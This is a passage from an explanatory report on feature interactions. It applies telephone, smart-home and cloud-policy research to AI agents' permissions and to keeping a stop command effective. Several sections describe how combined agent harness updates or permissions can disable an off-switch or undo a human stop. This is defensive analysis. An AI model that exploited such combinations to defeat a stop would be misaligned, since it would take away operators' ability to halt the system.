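### Pairs, triples and the evidence from agents

Spera contrasts the model with "pairwise" graphs, in which each arrow leads from one node to one other node. The term describes the arrows and does not refer to testing permissions in pairs. Testing every pair of permissions would reveal the three-node counterexample, but it could miss a rule with three or more premises.

Testing pairs of agents differs from testing pairs of permissions because each agent may hold several permissions. *Safety as Computation* (2026) counts at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide a rule's k premises between two parties so that each is safe alone. For three premises there are three ways, and testing the two agents together would reveal the danger in every case. But if three agents hold one premise each, no test of two agents will reveal it.

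Evidence from telephones suggested that failures needing three features are extremely rare, but they may be less rare in agents that change their own settings. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the "harness", the program around an AI model that supplies its memory, instructions, skills and tools. Some harnesses update these parts automatically as the agent gains experience. In one of the paper's examples, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, while an update to the memory adds a new account. Neither update alone gives Bob access to that account, but together they do.

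The researchers produced updates using existing methods that were not designed to cause harm, and tested them on an agent that used the language model Qwen3-32B. For each pair of updates, they ran each task with the original harness, with each update alone, and with both updates. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe and still useful in the first three runs, and its actions in the last run showed that the harm came from the combination. For combinations of three updates, each update alone and each pair also had to pass.

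| Set of test tasks | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

The 18 unsafe triples are direct evidence that testing updates in pairs isn't enough. The rates are harder to use. For pairs, they range from under 2% to 18%, partly because Agent Security Bench covers a much broader mix of tasks, while the other sets concentrate on tasks where updates are more likely to affect each other. The rates also cover only one model and harmful actions in general, so they don't measure how often an update would disable an off-switch.

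Spera's best-known figure is that 42.6% of 900 records of AI models using several tools for ordinary tasks contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. In Spera's example of such a step, a travel agent program can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. The figure suggests that rules with several premises are common in agents' work, so a graph whose arrows each link one node to another would often misdescribe that work. It doesn't measure how often safe permissions combine to produce something forbidden, so it is weaker evidence of danger than it may sound.

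Nor do the "AND-violations" that Spera found in 38.2% of the relevant cases with one type of planner. These were ordering mistakes, in which the planner started a step before everything that step needed was ready.

The 42.6% comes from two public collections, with rates of 47.4% and 36.5%. In the first, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the records. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections to test the rule against independent labels. However, the companion paper gives the same percentage for sessions in a telephone company's system. Until someone repeats the count, the safest conclusion is only that joint dependencies are common.

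### When an addition takes something away

Spera's model is monotone, meaning that adding something never removes a result that held before. *Safety as Computation* lists this as an assumption. It is reasonable for abilities that accumulate, but an added permission can also disable an off-switch. If the company represented "an engineer can stop the job" as an ordinary result, no addition could remove it from the closure, so the model would show a working off-switch whatever permissions the agent received.

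A partial fix is to name the loss as a forbidden result. The company could add a rule that derives "stop disabled" from "restart any job" and "get stopped jobs going again overnight". The closure then contains "stop disabled" as soon as the agent has both the permission and the instruction. This method finds only losses that someone has written a rule for, but it can follow long chains from permissions that seem unrelated to stopping.

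The repair doesn't work well for protections. Suppose a program that disables unused accounts leads to "nobody can send the stop command". Giving another engineer a working account solves the problem, but the forbidden result stays in the closure, because in a monotone model an unsafe set remains unsafe whatever someone adds. As Spera's companion paper shows, the model can't express any question whose answer could change from yes to no after an addition. A reviewer could get around this by making "there is no second account" a premise and deleting it when someone creates the account, but somebody would then have to keep the list of missing protections up to date.

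The model also doesn't represent time. Once a permission or result is in the closure, it stays there, and the order of events makes no difference. For Bob, the buyer who could later authorise payment for his own order, a closure of his current rights misses the danger. A closure of every right he has ever held catches it, but also raises an alarm when he has no open orders. The model can't add up delays either. The confirmation step and the wait to finish a record together broke the 45-second limit. A rule could derive "stop too slow" from the two, but only after someone had added up their times separately.

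Telephone engineers found that additions can undermine the base system too. Calder and colleagues report that a new feature nearly always requires a change to the original service. Before call waiting, for example, a caller who dialled a busy line heard the engaged tone. Call waiting changed that, so any earlier check that relied on it no longer held. The second statement in the administrator's argument fails in this way, because the check was correct for the original system but the system has since changed.

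Velthuijsen, who first set out this problem, proposed using non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. The rule "a busy line gives the engaged tone", for example, would hold until someone added a feature that made an exception. Most researchers kept to monotone methods and found special ways to handle the changes. Hall, who described the e-mail loop, separated a feature's "foreground" behaviour from the "background" behaviour of the ordinary service. Not every change a feature made to the service then counted as a conflict, which eliminated many false alarms.

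An update to an agent's tool can change the rules without changing any permissions. The company would need to compute the closure again after such an update, even if nobody had requested anything new. If the update adds a single rule, this takes at most one more run of the method.

### Checks that state their assumptions

Separate checks can support a conclusion about the whole if each one states what it depends on. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a designer shows that a part meets its guarantee as long as its surroundings meet an assumption, and then shows that the other parts satisfy that assumption. An approver might record that the right to restart jobs is safe for this agent as long as it can't mute alerts. Anyone who later reviews a request for the right to mute alerts can see the conflict. Spera's counterexample doesn't defeat this method, because the approver claims only that u₁ is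 safe without u₂.

Spera points out that assume-guarantee methods usually check a fixed system against a stated property, while a closure shows everything a growing set of permissions can reach. The two can work together. An approver who didn't think of alerts could compute a closure to find the missing assumption.

Parts often depend on each other, so arguing from safe parts to a safe whole looks circular. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows when the argument is still sound. For example, two programs might each hold a number, starting at 0, and repeatedly copy the other's number. Each program keeps its number at 0 as long as the other does. Both numbers stay at 0 forever, because one would have to change first and neither can.

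Each program also meets a different guarantee, that its number will eventually become 1 and stay there if the other's does. But this doesn't mean that either number will ever become 1, and in fact both stay at 0.

A "safety property" requires that something bad never happens, while a "liveness property" requires that something good eventually happens. A safety property fails at a definite moment. Circular reasoning about parts that rely on each other's guarantees works if the assumptions are safety properties and each part keeps its guarantee for at least one step after its assumption fails, because then no part can be the first to break its guarantee.

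This affects how to write a requirement for stopping. Suppose two services each wait for the other to stop first, to avoid losing messages. Both could pass a check that each eventually stops if the other does, yet neither ever stops. "Stopped by noon" is a safety property, because it fails at a definite time. Checking it would reveal the problem, since both services would still be running at noon and neither service's guarantee would hold longer than its assumption.

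### Guarantees that a connection destroys

Some guarantees can fail when parts are combined, even if every part works exactly as it did when it was checked. In the late 1980s, the computer security researcher McCullough showed that connecting two systems that handle both secret and public information could produce a leak, even though each system met an accepted definition of keeping secrets.

For example, one program has a secret that is either "yes" or "no". It tosses a coin and publishes the secret if the coin lands heads, or the opposite if it lands tails. Its answer is "yes" half the time whatever the secret is, so readers learn nothing about the secret. A second program publishes its coin tosses for a lottery, which is also harmless. But if the first program takes its coin toss from the second, anyone who reads both outputs can work out the secret. McCullough also defined a stricter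 property, called restrictiveness, that still holds when systems are connected.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) helps explain the difference. A reviewer can check a requirement such as "the program never deletes this file" one run at a time. Secrecy requires comparing runs. For every run in which the secret is "yes", there must be another in which it is "no" that looks the same to outsiders. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty. Connecting a part to others can rule out some of its possible runs. If none of the original runs deleted the file, none of the remaining runs will, but the connection can remove the "no" run that kept outsiders from inferring that the secret was "yes".

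The ability to stop a system also depends on which runs are possible. A reviewer can check the requirement "Every stop command takes effect within 45 seconds" one run at a time, and it holds automatically if nobody can send a command. A program that disables unused accounts could therefore meet this requirement while making the system impossible to stop. The company also needs to require that an authorised person can send the command whenever the system is running. Tests of how the system responds to a stop command don't cover this, because they begin after somebody has sent one.

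## Finding interactions before a system runs

An analyst can check a combination of features against a written requirement, such as "an authorised person can always stop this system", before anyone switches the features on. Calder and colleagues sort the formal methods for doing this by whether the analyst describes the features' requirements, their behaviour, or both.

A system with two features is enough to compare them. Its workers are programs that do routine jobs, such as converting files. The first feature is a supervisor, a program that watches the workers and must have any worker that is down running again within 10 seconds. The second is a stop command, which must keep a worker that a person has stopped down until a person releases it.

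### Comparing requirements and behaviour

An analyst who doesn't know how the features work can still translate their requirements into logic and run a program that looks for contradictions. Here the program finds that two requirements conflict when an engineer stops a worker and doesn't release it within 10 seconds, because one requires the worker to be running and the other requires it to be down. The method is useful before anyone has built the features, but it can't reveal a feature that fails to do what its designer intended.

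An analyst can also compare behaviour alone, by describing each feature as a state machine, a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. In *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) did this for six telephone features. They stacked the machines on top of the basic telephone service in order of priority. A message enters at the top, and each machine can pass it down unchanged, replace it or consume it. For example, when a line is busy, call waiting consumes the busy message, so a feature lower in the stack never receives it. They worked out how to detect four types of interaction from such descriptions. They wanted a tool to do the comparison because there were too many combinations of features for people to examine.

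Analysts who compare behaviour usually look for general signs of trouble, such as endless loops or deadlocks, in which features wait for each other forever. They don't have to write requirements first, so Calder and colleagues think this approach may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted. It could have caught the e-mail loop, in which every feature met its requirement. But a search for deadlocks would not flag the supervisor, which only starts a worker that was down.

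The third approach uses both descriptions and checks whether the combined behaviour meets all the requirements, as in the formal definition of a feature interaction. One way to do this is model checking, in which a program explores a model's possible states to test whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the program produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

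Writing the descriptions can be useful in itself. Calder and colleagues report that many researchers had to resolve ambiguities in their features to do so. In the example, "down" is ambiguous. Before the stop command existed, a worker was down only if it had crashed, so the supervisor's designer had no reason to distinguish a crash from a stop.

### A stop that the supervisor undoes

A model checker would produce a short counterexample for the two features.

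| Time | Event | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An engineer stops the worker | Down |
| 8 seconds | The supervisor finds the worker down and starts it | Running |

The worker is running although nobody has released it. The two requirements contradict each other, so the repair has to weaken one of them. The supervisor must now restart any worker that is down unless its latch, which stores the stop state, is set. The stop command sets the latch, a person's release clears it, and the supervisor checks it before starting a worker.

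This repair can still fail if the steps happen in an unlucky order. Suppose a worker crashes and the supervisor reads the latch, which is clear. The engineer then presses stop, which sets the latch, but the supervisor has already checked it and starts the worker. To prevent this, the supervisor must check the latch and start the worker in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The stop command must also set the latch before it halts the worker, or the supervisor could restart the worker in between. A tester would have to press stop at exactly the right moment to find either problem, but a model checker can try every order of the steps in its model.

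With both precautions, the model has only four states, which a reviewer can check by hand:

| Worker | Latch | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Clear | The worker crashes, or a person presses stop |
| Down | Clear | The supervisor starts the worker, or a person presses stop |
| Running | Set | The stop command halts the worker |
| Down | Set | A person releases the worker |

Once a worker is down with its latch set, it stays in that state until a person releases the latch, as intended.

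### A backup that clears the latch

Suppose the company adds a restore feature, which saves each worker's settings every night and puts them back if they become damaged. Its requirement is that the settings match the backup after a restore. The latch is one of those settings.

| Features running together | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and stop | The supervisor leaves a latched worker alone | Pass |
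| Stop and restore | A restore can clear the latch, but nothing starts the worker | Pass |
| Supervisor and restore | There is no stop command, so the latch is always clear | Pass |
| All three | A restore clears the latch and the supervisor starts the worker | Fail |

The failure takes four steps:

1. At 2 a.m. the restore feature saves the settings of a running worker, including its clear latch.
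2. At 9 a.m. an engineer stops the worker, which sets the latch.
3. At 9.20 a.m. the worker's settings become damaged, and the restore feature puts back the 2 a.m. copy. The latch is now clear.
4. Within 10 seconds, the supervisor finds a worker that is down with a clear latch, and starts it.

The supervisor and the restore feature both met their requirements, and a reviewer who tested every pair would have approved the system.

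The fix is to keep the latch out of the backup and store it where only the stop and release commands can change it. The restore feature's requirement must also change to restoring every setting except the latch. If the supervisor can't read the latch, it should treat it as set, because otherwise a disk fault could undo a stop. The drawback is that a crashed worker may then stay down until someone looks at it.

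The problem would have shown up sooner if the company had also required that only a person's release may clear the latch. The stop command and the restore feature together violate this requirement, even though the worker stays down. The original requirement covers only whether the worker is running, which is the last thing to go wrong. Adding a requirement about something the stop depends on can therefore turn a failure involving three features into one involving two, which is easier to find.

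### State explosion and filtering

One worker with a latch has four states. Ten such workers together have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, and twenty have about 1.1 trillion. This growth is called state explosion. Calder and colleagues found that it was a problem in nearly all the work that checked behaviour against properties. Only a few methods could explore every state, so many researchers examined selected or incomplete behaviour.

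Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *IoTSan*, compared two models of a smart home with two apps and seven devices. One model allowed events to overlap, and the other processed all the consequences of each outside event before starting the next.

| Outside events | Events can overlap | One event at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 2 | 56.5 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 | 139 minutes | 1 second |
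| 4 | Unfinished after a week | 1 second |

On several small systems, the faster model found every violation that the slower one did. But it would miss the case where the supervisor acts on an out-of-date reading of the latch, because the engineer's stop arrives in the middle of the supervisor's response. The faster model also slowed down eventually, taking more than 23 hours to check 11 events with five apps and ten devices.

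These times are for apps that didn't violate any property. For two pairs of apps that did, the model checker found the violations within a second using either model. A model checker can stop as soon as it finds one failure, but it has to explore everything to show that there are none. A team with little time can therefore still use a model checker to look for faults, as long as nobody treats an unfinished search as proof of safety.

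Filtering reduces the work by using a quick check to discard most combinations before the slower one begins. Calder and colleagues found that this was the preferred approach, and that many researchers accepted that automatic methods could only direct a thorough human analysis. Nguyen and colleagues filtered their apps by working out which ones could affect each other's events. On average, this reduced the amount of code the checker had to consider together by a factor of 3.4.

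A filter is safest if it discards only combinations that can't interact. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* describes a mechanical check of this type. Every interaction meets its criterion, but some harmless combinations do too, so people have to examine every combination it flags. A filter that discards combinations because they seem unlikely to interact saves more work but can miss real failures. In the example, a filter that keeps features with shared data would keep all three, because each reads or changes the latch. A reviewer who looked only at features for starting and stopping workers would discard the restore feature.

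Calder and colleagues found little evidence of how well any of these methods worked in industry. They surveyed a wide range of software engineering techniques, but only five papers reported industrial-scale studies. Most case studies of formal methods included few experiments and tested interactions that researchers already knew about, although the aim was to find new ones. However, Holzmann and Smith used the Spin model checker on parts of a commercial telephone server, and entrants in two contests found unexpected interactions. Companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, so the published record may understate how much they used them.

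### How many combinations to test

An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs of permissions, 1,140 triples, 4,845 quadruples, and 1,048,576 subsets of all sizes. If each check takes a minute, checking every pair takes about three hours, every triple 19 hours, and every quadruple 81 hours, or about two working weeks. Checking all the subsets would take about two years without a break.

A single test that switches on ten permissions covers all 120 combinations of three. But tests should also switch some permissions off, because one feature can hide a conflict between others. For example, a feature that blocked all restarts before noon would hide the failure at 9.20 a.m. A covering array is a set of tests that together include every combination of settings for any group of, say, four permissions.

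*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) estimates how much this helps. A device with 20 inputs that each take 10 values has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, far too many to test. Using a separate test for each combination of values of any four inputs would take 48,450,000 tests. If each test covers as many new combinations as possible, the number falls to about 10,000 at best, and perhaps 20,000 in practice. For 20 permissions that are either on or off, the same reasoning gives 2⁴ = 16 tests at best and perhaps 32 to 48 in practice.

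Kuhn and colleagues judged how large the combinations need to be by counting the conditions that had to hold at the same time to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes, that counts as two conditions. They analysed error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies.

| Software | What the researchers examined | Conditions needed |
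|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | The 109 of 342 recalls with enough detail | Two or fewer for 97%, and four at most |
| Mozilla web browser and Apache web server | Bug reports for early versions | One or two for over 70%, and six at most |
| NASA data system | 329 error reports from development and testing | Four at most |

LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* breaks down the web server's failures by the number of conditions needed to trigger them. A single condition triggered about 40% of the failures, a combination of two triggered another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. *Our Research Program*, a later page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a maximum of six conditions across thousands of failure reports.

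The results are good evidence that testing pairs finds most faults but not all. The maximum of six is less certain, because people are less likely to encounter and report a fault that needs eight conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that even testing combinations of up to six does not guarantee finding every defect. Testing pairs may also find a smaller share of faults where parts of a program meet. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of a spacecraft's planning software in which testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of some types of planning error, but only about half of the faults in the engine and the interfaces.

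The rarity of three-feature failures in telephones doesn't contradict the figures above, because a condition isn't the same as a feature or a permission. A failure involving only two features could still require four or five conditions to hold.

Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may be less effective when failures depend on a sequence of events. A test with the supervisor, the stop command and the restore feature all switched on will pass if the restore happens before the stop. The tester has to vary the order of events as well as the settings.

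### Smart-home apps

Smart homes gave researchers many real features to analyse. Many smart-home apps have public source code, and different people write apps that control the same lights, locks and valves. Two of the main studies used apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. These apps respond to events such as "motion detected" by sending commands to devices.

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) begins with an example in which one protection disables another. A smoke-alarm app opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers during a fire. A leak-detector app closes the main valve when its sensor gets wet. If there is a fire, the sprinklers wet the sensor, and the leak-detector app cuts off their water. The example illustrates the method and is not one of the paper's findings from the market. It also shows why the choice of requirements matters. One of the paper's requirements is that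 the water valve must be closed if there is a leak, and the leak-detector app disables the sprinklers by enforcing this requirement.

Their program extracted a model from the code of each of 65 apps and checked the models against 35 properties. Nine apps violated at least one property on their own. The researchers then examined 28 groups of apps that a user might install together. Three of the groups, which contained 17 apps in total, had 11 violations that didn't occur in any of the apps alone.

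Some of these were minor, such as a switch that received the same command twice. In a more serious case, switching something off made one app change the home's mode, a setting such as "home" or "away". Other apps responded to the new mode by turning off several devices, including the smoke detector and the security system. That disables the first step of a shutdown channel, noticing the problem. But the researchers chose the groups, so we can't use the three out of 28 to estimate how many homes have such combinations.

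Some violations are intentional. One app sounded an alarm when its flood sensor detected no water, which looked like a mistake. When Celik and colleagues asked about it on a SmartThings forum, a user said he used his flood sensor to know when his Christmas trees needed watering.

Nguyen and colleagues checked 150 apps in 76 configurations against 45 properties and found 147 violations. They attribute 135 to interactions between apps and 12 to failed devices or lost messages. But the 135 include at least one violation that a single app caused by turning off a heater on a cold night, so not all of them required a combination of apps.

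Many of the violations also depended on how people set up the apps. Seven student volunteers produced 70 of the configurations, and those configurations had 97 of the violations. Five of the seven misunderstood a thermostat app that could control either a heater or an air conditioner. They connected both, so the app would turn on the heater as well as the air conditioner in hot weather.

One violation required four apps. Two of them controlled the lights. When the lights went off at night, the third app, Good Night, changed the home's mode, and the fourth, Unlock Door, responded to the change by unlocking the front door while people slept. A review of Unlock Door alone could have caught part of the problem, because its description suggested that it unlocked the door only when a user asked.

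Nguyen and colleagues also found that none of the apps checked whether a device had carried out a command. If a program sent stop commands without this check, an engineer might not learn that the machine was offline and had never received the command.

### What the smart-home tools miss

Each tool leaves out part of the system. Celik and colleagues' tool found 17 of the 20 known violations in a test on 17 deliberately flawed apps, but it doesn't cover permissions that change while an app is running. Nguyen and colleagues' tool can handle about 30 apps, but not apps that find and control devices the user didn't choose. To save memory, it stores a short code for each state instead of the state itself. Two states can have the same code, so the tool may skip a state it has never examined.

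Neither tool explicitly models how one device affects another through the room they share, as when a heater warms a temperature sensor. A later tool, IoTCOM, includes such links. But according to a comparison in *TAPInspector* (2021), it doesn't model events that happen at the same time, delays in carrying out rules, or liveness properties. It therefore can't show that a stop command will eventually take effect, or will do so before a deadline.

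In *Detecting and Handling IoT Interaction Threats in Multi-Platform Multi-Control-Channel Smart Homes*, Chi, Zeng and Du (2023) identify a gap in all three tools that matters more for off-switches. The tools look for interactions between automatic rules, but not between a rule and a person operating a device by hand. They could therefore approve a home in which a rule turns a device back on whenever someone switches it off. An analyst has to include the engineer's actions in the model to find the supervisor's conflict with the stop command.

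### Android apps and cloud policies

Similar tools check permissions on phones and in cloud computing. COVERT, an analyser for Android, extracts a model of each app and checks the models together for permission leaks between apps, including the re-delegation that Felt and colleagues studied. When a new app is installed, COVERT only has to extract that app's model. But a tool that works from an app's code can miss anything the app downloads later.

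Cloud companies let customers write policies that determine who can do what, and a large customer may have thousands of them. Amazon's Zelkova translates these policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. An administrator could use it to check whether any request from outside the company could read a certain folder. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the result covers every request the model can represent, including ones that no tester would have tried. Amazon also designed a policy language, Cedar, that leaves out features such as loops so that solvers can analyse it reliably.

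This kind of check tests what the policies allow at a given moment, so it can miss a harmful sequence of permitted actions. In the supervisor example, a solver could confirm that the restore feature may write to the settings and that the supervisor may start any worker with a clear latch, both of which the company intended. To find the failure this way, an administrator would have to ask which programs can change the latch, and the answer would include the restore feature.

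## Deciding which feature wins a conflict

An analyst who finds a conflict before a system runs can have someone rewrite one of the features, as with the supervisor that now checks the latch. Rewriting is rarely possible when two companies' features first meet on a customer's phone line, so the running system has to notice a conflict and settle it within moments. Tsang and Magill (1998), in *The network operator's perspective*, expected regulators in many countries to make established telephone companies open their networks to other providers, which makes such meetings more likely.

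### Tables of winners

A feature manager is a program that sits between the features and the rest of the network and decides which features may act. The simplest kind uses tables. Calder and colleagues describe one such design, in which the manager looks up a pair of features, checks whether one is active, and then allows or blocks the other.

Cisco's *System Description Release 4.4* (2007) describes a commercial telephone exchange that uses fixed tables to resolve conflicts between features. Each call passes a series of checkpoints, such as the moment when the exchange finds the line busy. If two of a subscriber's features respond at the same checkpoint, a precedence table determines which one acts. Call waiting normally takes precedence over the feature that forwards calls when the line is busy, so the first new caller during a conversation gets call waiting and the exchange forwards any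 others. Another table lists which features an active feature switches off. The telephone companies that buy the exchange choose which features to offer but can't change either table.

A footnote shows why ranking features in pairs may not be enough, using three features: distinctive ringing for chosen callers, rejection of anonymous calls, and forwarding of all calls. When a subscriber has only two of them, distinctive ringing takes priority over either of the others, and rejection takes priority over forwarding. But when a subscriber has all three, forwarding takes priority over the other two. So if a subscriber with rejection and forwarding adds distinctive ringing, the exchange starts forwarding the anonymous calls it used to reject.

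Whoever writes the tables has to know every feature in advance. Adding one feature to the 38 in the first Intelligent Network standard would create 38 more pairs to consider. Calder and colleagues point out that competing companies keep the details of their services private, and that in an open market nobody can list all the services in use.

A correct table doesn't help if the manager has incorrect information about which features are active. For example, if the manager detected a stop by reading a latch in the worker's settings, it would find no conflict once the restore feature had cleared the latch.

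### Trying each response first

Another kind of manager needs no list of known conflicts. Marples, Magill and Smith (1995), in *An Infrastructure for Feature Interaction Resolution in a Multiple Service Environment*, borrowed an idea from databases: features only propose responses to an event, and a manager accepts or rejects them. Marples and Magill (1998), in *The Use of Rollback to Prevent Incorrect Operation of Features*, developed this further. Their manager assumes that there is an interaction whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, explains how it works:

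1. Software wrapped around each feature makes a copy of it, so that the feature can return to its present state later.
2. The manager passes the event to all the features and collects their responses.
3. If several features respond, the manager feeds one of the responses to the copies to see what would follow. It continues until no feature responds any further.
4. The manager rolls the features back to their earlier state and tries the next response.
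5. The results form a tree, with a branch for each way the call could go. Once someone has chosen a branch, the manager carries it out for real.

For example, when a second caller reaches a busy line, one branch might play the call-waiting tone. Another might forward the call to a new number, where voice mail would answer. Following each branch to its end also reveals cases where one feature's response triggers another feature.

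The method is better at finding conflicts than at settling them. In Reiff-Marganiec's account, a network operator picks a branch the first time a conflict occurs, and a database supplies that choice whenever the conflict recurs. Calder and colleagues mention a simple order of precedence instead. Reiff-Marganiec replaced the operator with rules, such as removing duplicate branches, keeping the branches that satisfy the most features, and applying priorities.

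A stop command must take priority before the system counts how many features each outcome would satisfy. Suppose an engineer has stopped a worker that both the supervisor and a report scheduler need. Restarting it satisfies two features and leaving it down satisfies one, so counting would restart the worker despite the engineer's command.

Because the manager treats each feature as a closed box, the method suits old equipment and features from different firms. But the manager must be able to intercept, delay and block every message. It can do this at a central point in an office's private exchange, but a public network may have no such point because several exchanges can control parts of one call. Reiff-Marganiec nevertheless extended the approach to public networks. The features must also have no side effects beyond a few known ones, such as changing the status of a line, because the manager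 has to be able to undo a trial run, which is possible with call forwarding but not with a sent e-mail.

The manager also fails to detect conflicts in which one feature keeps another from receiving an event it needs. For example, call waiting can prevent the busy signal that automatic callback needs. Only call waiting then responds, so the manager detects no conflict. A shutdown that depends on an alert could fail unnoticed in the same way if another feature prevented the alert.

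### Negotiation between features

In Griffeth and Velthuijsen's negotiation method, a program represents each feature, and the programs exchange proposals and counter-proposals until they find a result that all of them accept. A separate negotiator can suggest solutions that have worked before. In a later version by other researchers, each feature rates possible results from 0 to 100 on a shared "blackboard", and the result with the highest rating wins. Calder and colleagues report that the telephone company Mitel used a blackboard in a product, but they found no conclusive study of how well any run-time method worked in industry.

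To negotiate, features need a common language for expressing goals, and someone has to define in advance which goals conflict. Features from different firms can take part if all the firms adopt that language. In the telephone networks of the time, features could hardly communicate with each other, so negotiation often required changes to the network.

Ratings also give each firm a reason to score its own features highly. Even if every firm is honest, a stop command rated 95 would lose to another feature rated 96, so an operator who needs a guaranteed stop can't rely on negotiation between features.

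### A fixed order along the call

In Distributed Feature Composition, which Jackson and Zave published in 1998, each feature is a box, and a call runs through a chain of boxes from the caller's features to those of the person called. A box passes on signals that don't concern it, and can change, absorb or create others. It doesn't depend on which boxes are next to it, so a company can add a feature without rewriting the rest.

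The result depends on the order of the boxes. In one of Zave's examples, call blocking plays an unwanted caller a ringing sound without ringing any phone. If the call reaches voice mail before call blocking, voice mail detects an unanswered call and invites the caller to leave a message. If call blocking comes first, the call never reaches voice mail.

When a call changes destination, the chain also has to include the new recipient's features. In another of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on do-not-disturb. Her phone rings anyway, because the network doesn't apply her setting to forwarded calls.

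Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, used Braithwaite and Atlee's stack of features, in which higher features receive messages first and can refuse changes that lower ones request. In one example, a hold button lets people put the receiver down without ending the call, because the hold feature absorbs the disconnect message before it reaches the basic telephone service. Users want this, but any feature above a stop command could absorb the command in the same way, so the stop command belongs at the top of the stack.

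*Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2005) notes that many methods settle interactions by priority. A new feature then needs only one place in the order instead of a separate rule for each pair, although someone still has to understand the feature well enough to choose its place. But a single order can't express exceptions like the one in Cisco's footnote.

When features come from different firms, a network's owner can set their order within that network, but there may be nobody who controls the whole chain. In *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, Lennox and Schulzrinne expected providers that were competing or unaware of each other to have little interest in cooperating. They also noted that one internet phone can contact another directly, bypassing a company's servers and any features running on them. A firewall can close this gap by allowing only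 calls that the company's server has approved.

### Ending the call

A manager that detects a conflict often has too little information to choose well. According to Calder and colleagues, many run-time methods therefore end the call. They think this may be reasonable because "a single call is very cheap". Ending the call annoys the users at most, while a cleverer solution could require a lot of computation and still confuse them.

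A dropped call does little harm because the caller can dial again and an idle line is normally safe. Stopping other systems can do much more harm. If a payment program stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the money is missing until someone repairs the records. If a program that sends alerts stops, nobody may notice the next fault.

Before making a stop the default, designers should therefore check what state it leaves behind and what else depends on the stopped program. Leaving one of the supervisor's file-converting workers down is usually much like dropping a call, since someone can restart the worker later. A default stop also creates a security risk, because anyone who can provoke a conflict can stop the system.

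Even on the telephone, the default isn't safe for every call. If another feature conflicts with a 911 call, that feature has to yield so the call can continue.

### An operator who can't be put on hold

To start a three-way call on a traditional phone, a subscriber briefly presses the hook, which puts the first person on hold, and then dials the second. This conflicts with a rule that nobody may put a 911 operator on hold. Cisco's exchange gives 911 priority. Once a caller has reached a 911 operator, it ignores any press of the hook for the rest of the call, so the caller can't start a three-way call. It also switches off call waiting, so no tone interrupts the conversation.

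Someone talking to a sick relative can press the hook and add a 911 operator to the call, but someone who dials 911 first can't add the relative. The rule protects the operator's connection, but it also prevents some three-way calls that would help.

Another entry in Cisco's tables seems to contradict this, because it lists 911 among the features that are switched off while call hold is in use. Cisco doesn't explain the entry. It could mean that the exchange withholds only the special treatment of an emergency call, not the call itself. Anyone reviewing the exchange would need to find out whether a 911 call still goes through.

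Traditional networks usually went further and kept a 911 call open until the operator ended it, even if the caller tried to hang up. Lennox and Schulzrinne explain that this protection fails when the phone controls the call, as internet phones do, because the network can't stop the phone from ending it. A rule about which feature wins therefore works only to the extent that the rule's owner can control the losing feature.

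### Calling the caller back

An emergency call may drop before the operator has learned enough to send help. The operator then calls back, but do-not-disturb may block the call, or forwarding may send it to an answering machine. Both features are working as designed, since they handle the operator's call like any other.

An earlier internet standard let a phone remember which network domain it had called in an emergency, and accept calls from the same domain for a while afterwards. *Public Safety Answering Point (PSAP) Callback* (Schulzrinne, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways this can fail. A company may use one server for outgoing calls and another for incoming ones, so the server that handles the return call has no record of the emergency call. Or one emergency centre may pass the caller to another, which then calls back from a domain that the phone doesn't recognise.

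The standard RFC 7090 defines a mark, "psap-callback", for the priority field of a call request. Phones and servers that recognise the mark can let the call past do-not-disturb, forwarding and similar features. The standard leaves what they do to local policy, so the mark doesn't guarantee an override. Equipment that doesn't recognise the mark must treat the call as ordinary.

Office phone software can override both features without the mark. Release 15 of Cisco's Unified Communications Manager gives each emergency call a number from a reserved pool and records which phone made the call. When the emergency centre dials that number, the software rings the phone even if its user has set do-not-disturb or is forwarding all calls. The record lasts for up to three hours, or until another emergency call from the same location uses the number. An office needs five numbers to support five emergency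 calls at once.

This override can also interact with a feature that some offices use to let employees log in at any desk and receive their calls there. If an employee dials 911, gets cut off and logs out, the return call fails. If the employee then logs in at another phone, the return call goes there but overrides only forwarding, not do-not-disturb. An employee who moves to another desk to get away from a fire could therefore miss the call.

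Restarting another Cisco product, described in Cisco's *Enhanced 911 Services*, can also break the link, because a reboot erases the record of which phone last called 911. Avaya's *Interactions for Emergency Calls from Unnamed IP Endpoints* (2020) recommends giving a restricted phone its own extension number so that an emergency centre's return call can reach it.

### Faked emergencies

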